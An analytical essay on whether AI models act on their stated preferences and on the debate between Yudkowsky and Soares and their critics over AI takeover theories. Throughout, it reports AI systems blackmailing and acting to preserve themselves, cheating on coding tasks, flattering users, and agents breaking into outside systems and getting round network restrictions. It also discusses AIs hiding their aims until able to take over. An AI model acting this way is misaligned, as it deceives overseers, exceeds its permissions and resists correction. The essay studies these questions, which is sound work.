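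Forced choices also hide the gaps in preferences that Thornley described, because a model that can't compare Rome with Oslo still has to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat a model that always picks the first option as indifferent. One could check this by seeing whether the model switches when the second option gains a small benefit, like the extra £1 for Rome.

### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

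Several critics had said in 2025 that a model's answers to such questions don't show how it would act. One listed evidence that would be more convincing, including the advice a model gives in a military conflict, its cost-benefit calculations for charities, and the risks to workers it accepts when running a company. These critics were asking for a harder test before anyone knew its result, which is different from rejecting a result without saying what evidence would be better.

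Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a test of this general kind on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first confirmed that a utility function fits the models' choices. It correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit it. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Other AI models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

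| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| An appeal to make an effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", or "a skilled essayist" (and so on for each task) | 61.2% |
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no sponsor | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and the other rows make this result harder to dismiss. An appeal for effort improved the models' work, so they could evidently do better, and the judges could tell the difference. The models did not simply ignore the sponsor either, because harmful causes made their work worse. But the result concerns only the quality of short pieces of writing. Zhou and Ackerman also cite 2026 research by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused,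 but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

*Value Leakage* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. In one experiment, models worked on a task that led to a donation, and how long they kept working depended on who would receive the money. Sceptics who accept Zhou and Ackerman's result have no good reason to ignore this one, because it also concerns what models do, not just what they say they prefer.

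Other research suggests that models' preferences depend on the situation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The answers implied more concern for the other player and for the environment than the choices did.

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between ordinary and premium products. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one increased premium choices by 248%. That need not be inconsistent, since people reasonably spend more on treats. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account increased premium choices by 36%, the smallest effect of any cue, but this increase is harder to justify because the money buys the same things.

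Supporters of the optimiser account can fairly set some results aside. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single stable utility function can reproduce models' judgments in dollars, but the models were judging on behalf of a person described to them. Inconsistency in that task is weak evidence about any goals the models themselves may have.

Zhou and Ackerman's result is harder to set aside, because their models already had the consistent rankings that Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign of emerging goals. A supporter could still expect larger models to act on their rankings more, since the largest models in the 2025 experiments also followed their rankings most closely in free answers. That supporter could say now how often the preferred outcome should win when someone repeats the competition with a more capable model.

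## May a theory of superintelligent AI leave today's systems outside its domain?

Anyone who predicts that larger models will act on their preferences can check the prediction when a larger model comes out. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a claim that is much harder to check. They argue that if developers use anything like today's methods to train an AI far more capable than people, it will want things that people don't want and will kill everyone while getting them. They think the friendliness of today's chatbots reveals little about what such an AI would want.

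### The charge

In November 2025 three critics accused them of protecting the theory from evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, do not ask to see a hostile superintelligence, which they agree would be unreasonable. They ask for testable predictions about the AI systems that already exist. If a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives only makes predictions about future superintelligence, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". (The three founded Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate all valuable work, while MIRI depends on donors who worry about AI. Readers have accused both sides of believing what pays.)

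Yudkowsky and Soares had written for years about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. Barnett and colleagues also complain that the two didn't foresee language models, or that models this good at language would be easy to make friendly, and said after each surprise that their theory had allowed for it.

Barnett and colleagues leave open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or had always been vague, and say the result is the same. But these are different faults, because reinterpreting a claim after it fails is immunisation, while a claim that was always vague had little empirical content to protect. The only way to tell which happened is to read what MIRI's researchers wrote at the time.

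### Friendly chatbots and home-made cookies

Yudkowsky and Soares discount a chatbot's friendly behaviour because developers train it until it sounds friendly, so it would sound friendly whatever else it wanted. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anybody. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence.

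They are right that cookies aren't evidence of poison, but the comparison leaves out the training. If a manager had fired everyone who didn't bring cookies, the cookies wouldn't be much evidence of generosity either. Likewise, if both theories make a friendly answer nearly certain, getting one barely changes the odds between them.

That reasoning covers only behaviour that training makes nearly certain. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use these models every day, often in situations that were not in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares's theory implied a one in a thousand chance of open hostility in each conversation, and a rival theory implied none. Then 10,000 independent peaceful conversations would favour the rival by about 22,000 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to explain why we should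 see almost no hostility in today's systems.

They do not ignore those systems altogether. In an online appendix they list six kinds of behaviour that they say fit a theory of "alien drives":

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailing, scheming and writing worms (programs that copy themselves between computers);
- several models choosing to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that the AI company Anthropic had invented;
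- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks;
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler";
- ChatGPT flattering its users excessively after an update;
- chatbots driving users to delusion and suicide.

Developers train models to behave well, so bad behaviour that survives the training is more informative than good behaviour. That is a reason to count bad behaviour as evidence and good behaviour as noise, whereas astrologers have no such reason to count their successful predictions and ignore the failures. But if bad behaviour that survives training supports the theory, a marked decline in it, in situations nobody had trained the models for, has to count against the theory. Its supporters could say in advance how large a decline would change their minds.

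### What had MIRI said before?

Barnett had made the historical complaint more carefully two years earlier, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He separated three things an AI project might need to achieve:

- the AI understands what people value;
- developers can get from it a usable statement of those values, which says how good or bad any outcome would be;
- the AI pursues those values.

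Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to fail to understand human values. He claimed that MIRI had expected a usable statement of those values to be hard to get, and that GPT-4 already came close to providing one because it judged outcomes nearly as well as an average person. He concluded that MIRI's researchers should think alignment is easier than they once did. In his summary, they reply that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about those values.

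One disputed text is Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which describes an imaginary device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and flings her into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that the only safe device is one that shares all of its user's standards. In a note added in May 2024, he said his point was how much one has to get an AI to want, and denied having meant that AI would fail to understand people.

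Other dated statements help to settle what MIRI's researchers expected.

| Year | Statement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Yudkowsky says "Well said" to a remark that understanding an English sentence is nearly as hard as controlling the Earth's destiny | Understanding |
| 2013 | Rob Bensinger: a superintelligence will understand our values, but will keep the goals it got from programmers who didn't fully understand them | Stating and pursuing values |
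| 2016 | Soares: extracting someone's preferences safely from a model of that person would not be easy | Stating values |
| 2017 | Soares calls the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* fairly realistic; it floods the room because Mickey Mouse's instructions left out most of what he cares about | Stating values |
| 2017 | MIRI's research agenda: developers must build a system to pursue the intended goals, as well as to work them out | Pursuing values |

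The distinction between knowing and caring was thus in print years before GPT-4, so it was not invented to explain away chatbots. But the table also supports Barnett, because the 2010 remark suggests that Yudkowsky expected AI to master language only when it was already very powerful, too late to help people state their values. Bensinger has admitted that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to be so good at language so early, and that this changed some of their views.

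Yudkowsky told Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. Barnett replied that he had never said otherwise. Another critic in the same discussion said that everyone agrees about superintelligence and that the dispute is about what comes before it. In Lakatos's terms, MIRI lost a claim in its protective belt and kept its hard core, which Yudkowsky defended although Barnett had not attacked it. A theory's supporters may do this if they record the loss, as Bensinger did.

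It is less clear how much the lost claim matters. One participant suggested that a developer can now replace a long statement of human values with a short instruction, "ask GPT what's good". Someone objected that "phone a stranger and ask what's good" is just as short, and nobody thinks that telephones solved the problem. Others replied that a stranger is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas developers can build a language model into the AI. This seems a real advantage, but it doesn't make the AI care about the answer, and Barnett doesn't claim that it does.

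Barnett's 2023 argument is also a problem for the 2025 essay. If GPT-4 proved MIRI wrong about how hard it is to state human values, then MIRI had made a claim that evidence could count against. As with Marxism, the complaints that a theory has been refuted and that nothing could refute it must be about different claims. The 2023 complaint is stronger because anyone can check it against the old texts.

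### Can one predict the end without the middle?

Barnett has also complained that MIRI predicts almost nothing distinctive about the years before the disaster. By Barnett's account, Yudkowsky answers that end points are easier to predict than the paths to them. Defenders of this answer have offered several examples. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour. Few people can predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, but anyone can predict that it will beat them.

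An atom with a half-life of one minute has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of surviving for an hour, roughly one in a billion billion. The same theory also predicts that about 500 out of 1,000 such atoms will be left after one minute and 250 after two. Physicists trust its prediction for the hour because they have tested predictions like these. Likewise, Stockfish has a long record of won games. Critics of MIRI also gave the example of an astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth and can also predict where it will appear in the sky next month.

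The early history of flight is a better example for the defenders. Leonardo da Vinci expected that people would fly one day because birds do, and he was right, though not with the bird-like wings of the early designs. But birds show only that flight is possible. Barnett accepts the corresponding claim about AI, that machines cleverer than people are possible and could be dangerous. He objects to the much stronger claim that such machines will very probably kill everyone. To support that claim, a forecaster needs a theory with some record of success, even if the theory can't predict what next year's models will do.

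### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

One defender of MIRI argued that a theory is falsifiable only relative to another theory. Suppose some people predict that a fire in a room will spread and kill the dog. Their prediction is risky if their rivals expect the fire to go out, but not if their rivals expect it to spread and spare the dog, in which case neither side can refute the other for now. By this reasoning, MIRI made a risky prediction when most experts thought human-level AI was far away, and its present critics are no easier to refute than MIRI is.

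Another participant answered by comparing "Jesus will come again" with "Jesus will not come again". His return tomorrow would refute the second claim, but no day without his return can refute the first. The defender replied that each such day is still slight evidence against the first. But this is true only if believers give the return some probability on each day. Someone who refuses to do so has made an undated prediction, as Waltz did about the balance of power.

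Both sides are right, but about different questions. One question is which of two theories the evidence favours. Answering it requires comparing their predictions, and if they agree about the near future, an uneventful year favours neither. The other question is how much empirical content, in Popper's sense, each theory has on its own. "AI will kill everyone once it is powerful enough" rules out little unless someone says how powerful that is. The opposite claim, that AI will never do so, could be refuted on any day, although no one would survive to record the refutation.

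If MIRI and its critics expect the same things until the end, as the defender argues, then nothing that has happened so far can have strengthened MIRI's case against theirs. Someone replied that people can learn from reasoning alone, as mathematicians do. But Yudkowsky and Soares offered their six examples as evidence, so they evidently think the theories already differ about existing AI.

Being hard to test doesn't make a claim false. The Copernicans waited almost three centuries for anyone to measure the distance to a star. If being untestable counted against a claim, it would often count against the opposite claim too. This is a reason not to dismiss a theory, but it gives nobody a reason to believe it.

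S.K., who answered the essay paragraph by paragraph, argues that even a 20% chance of extinction would be reason enough not to build a superintelligence. That may well be right, but the claim that there is a 20% chance is much weaker than the claim in the book's title.

### Why would behaviour change?

Relativity explains why Newtonian mechanics fails at high speeds, and people can measure a body's speed without checking whether Newton's formula fails for it. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly need a reason why AI would behave differently beyond some level of capability, and a way to recognise that level. Their supporters have given two reasons.

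One reason to exclude today's systems is that, as S.K. points out, none of them could take over the world or survive without people, so a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when engineers can still correct an AI, and "after", when any attempt by the AI to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it. An AI that understood this might behave well until it was sure of winning.

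This reason follows from the theory and was not invented to explain away friendly chatbots. But it assumes that an AI has long-term aims and can hide them. The coherence argument and the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues found in existing models give little support to that assumption. The reason also makes the theory very hard to test, because both sides expect a weak AI to behave well.

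The other reason concerns new options and doesn't require an AI to hide anything. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and a taste for rich food, which reliably led to children and good nourishment until people invented contraceptives and ice cream. Similarly, training may give an AI desires that match its developers' intentions only while its options resemble those it had in training. If so, some new kind of unwanted behaviour should often appear when developers give AI systems more ability or freedom. This should happen long before any system could take over the world, so researchers can test the prediction now.

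Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial neural network. They think training is more like upbringing. For example, people who grow up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral usually come to agree.

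A reader of the essay replied that developers adjust all the network's connections using a fairly simple score and a fixed rule, which doesn't give them fine control over the goals it learns. The dispute is about how well training predicts behaviour in new situations, which researchers can study in existing systems, as they did in the video game with the moved coin.

The two reasons also bear on whether AI will become powerful gradually enough for people to correct it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long stage in which AI systems are about as hard to control as Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. They say people will notice and fix problems during that stage. If unwanted behaviour appears whenever an AI gets new options, people will probably have many chances to notice it. Gradual change helps much less if the AI is hiding its aims.

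Recognising the boundary is harder. Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence by what an AI is able to do. This is better than defining it by what the AI does, because if "superintelligence" meant an AI that takes over, their forecast would be true by definition. Testers could measure some of the relevant abilities in a sealed environment, such as whether an AI can copy itself or evade a shutdown. But according to one reader of their book, they argue that we shouldn't expect to know where the point of no return is. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it also lets a defender explain any year without a takeover by saying that AI had not reached that point yet.

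In the 2023 discussion, Vojta Kovarik, who was on MIRI's side of the argument, said he would be more optimistic if developers could make language models that nobody can "jailbreak", or trick into breaking their rules, even without separate filters. Developers might achieve this with existing kinds of models, so the domain of his view includes those models.

### What would "human drives" rule out?

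Barnett and colleagues say that all six examples in the appendix fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler's behaviour was human behaviour too. But people have done almost everything at some time, so a theory of human drives that gives no further detail is compatible with almost any behaviour.

The critics' inference also has the weakness that Yudkowsky and Soares find in treating friendly talk as evidence. Language models learn from human writing, so their bad behaviour is likely to look human whatever causes it. Testing one theory against the other would require cases where they make different predictions, and the table lists some possible cases.

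| Behaviour | Would favour human drives | Would favour alien drives |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Appeals to shame or sympathy reduce it about as much as they would in people | Such appeals make no difference, but odd details of the wording do |
| Cheating on coding tasks | It increases with pressure and temptation, as it does in people | It continues where no person would see any advantage in it |
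| Flattery | The model prefers compliments that people would enjoy | The model prefers strange text that merely gets high ratings |

S.K. offers some possible examples of alien drives. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it online. xAI had apparently instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and S.K. argues that almost no ordinary person would start playing "MechaHitler" because of such an instruction. Someone could answer that people have written plenty of mystical nonsense about spirals, and that internet users imitate Hitler to be provocative. If it is always possible to point to similar human behaviour, the human-drives theory is no easier to refute than its rival.

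The critics also set some evidence aside. Yudkowsky and Soares had pointed out that models act strangely when people jailbreak them. Barnett and colleagues reply that these cases reveal little about superintelligent AI, because there is no reason to expect anyone to choose its inputs in order to trick it. This is a scope condition of their own, and it is questionable because people already try to trick every popular chatbot. Even if the condition is sound, it does not exclude the Grok case, because Grok's instruction came from the company that made it.

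Both sides also use the phrase "what you train for" loosely. Yudkowsky and Soares say that you don't get it, and Barnett and colleagues say that you do. When ChatGPT started flattering users, OpenAI got what it had rewarded but not what it had intended, so each side could count the episode as support for its view.

Neither side deserves much credit for predicting that AI would exploit the way people score it, because this behaviour was already known. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. A commenter on the essay cites this case to deny that MIRI showed special insight. For the same reason, it is unimpressive that Barnett and colleagues expect more of this behaviour.

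In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett makes a more specific forecast. He expects AI systems with their own aims to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade with people rather than overthrow institutions by force. This forecast rules out many outcomes, but it too is mostly about future systems. If Yudkowsky and Soares must say what their theory implies for today's models, Barnett should do the same for his forecast.

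It may not matter much whether the drives are human. Several readers pointed out that a superintelligent person with selfish aims could be just as dangerous. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should accept AI that is morally similar to such humans. S.K. replies that superintelligent humans would keep most human instincts and would have to cooperate with one another.

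### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation during security tests. Yudkowsky and Soares had earlier said that AI systems steer in directions that only mostly coincide with being helpful. That description fits the break-ins, but it would also have fit a year with only minor misbehaviour.

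Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking (getting a high score in a way developers did not intend). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the largest attack and judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. That is close to reward hacking, so the critics can also say they expected something of the kind. But they had also written that models had become dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and anyone who had expected that trend to continue smoothly should have been surprised.

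The attack, which Yudkowsky also cited in his reply to Shah, fits the argument from new options, since more capable agents had found something to do that their developers had not intended. It fits the argument from opportunity badly, because an AI waiting until it could win would be unlikely to reveal itself with a break-in that its developers traced within days. A defender can say, perhaps correctly, that these agents were not clever enough to wait. But the argument from opportunity would then allow for both good behaviour from cautious AI and bad behaviour from careless AI.

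Critics could reply that the companies noticed the problem, published it, paused some of their training and strengthened their safeguards, much as people do with other technologies. But another OpenAI agent got round its network restrictions in September. OpenAI caught that agent too, so the episode doesn't refute the view that developers can make AI safe by trial and error, but it suggests the process may be slower than the essay implied.

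The two sides could now say what they expect from the next few generations of agents. If developers can correct the problem, unauthorised actions should become rarer per task even as agents become more capable. The decline should appear mainly where agents can tell that someone is watching if they are learning to hide their aims.
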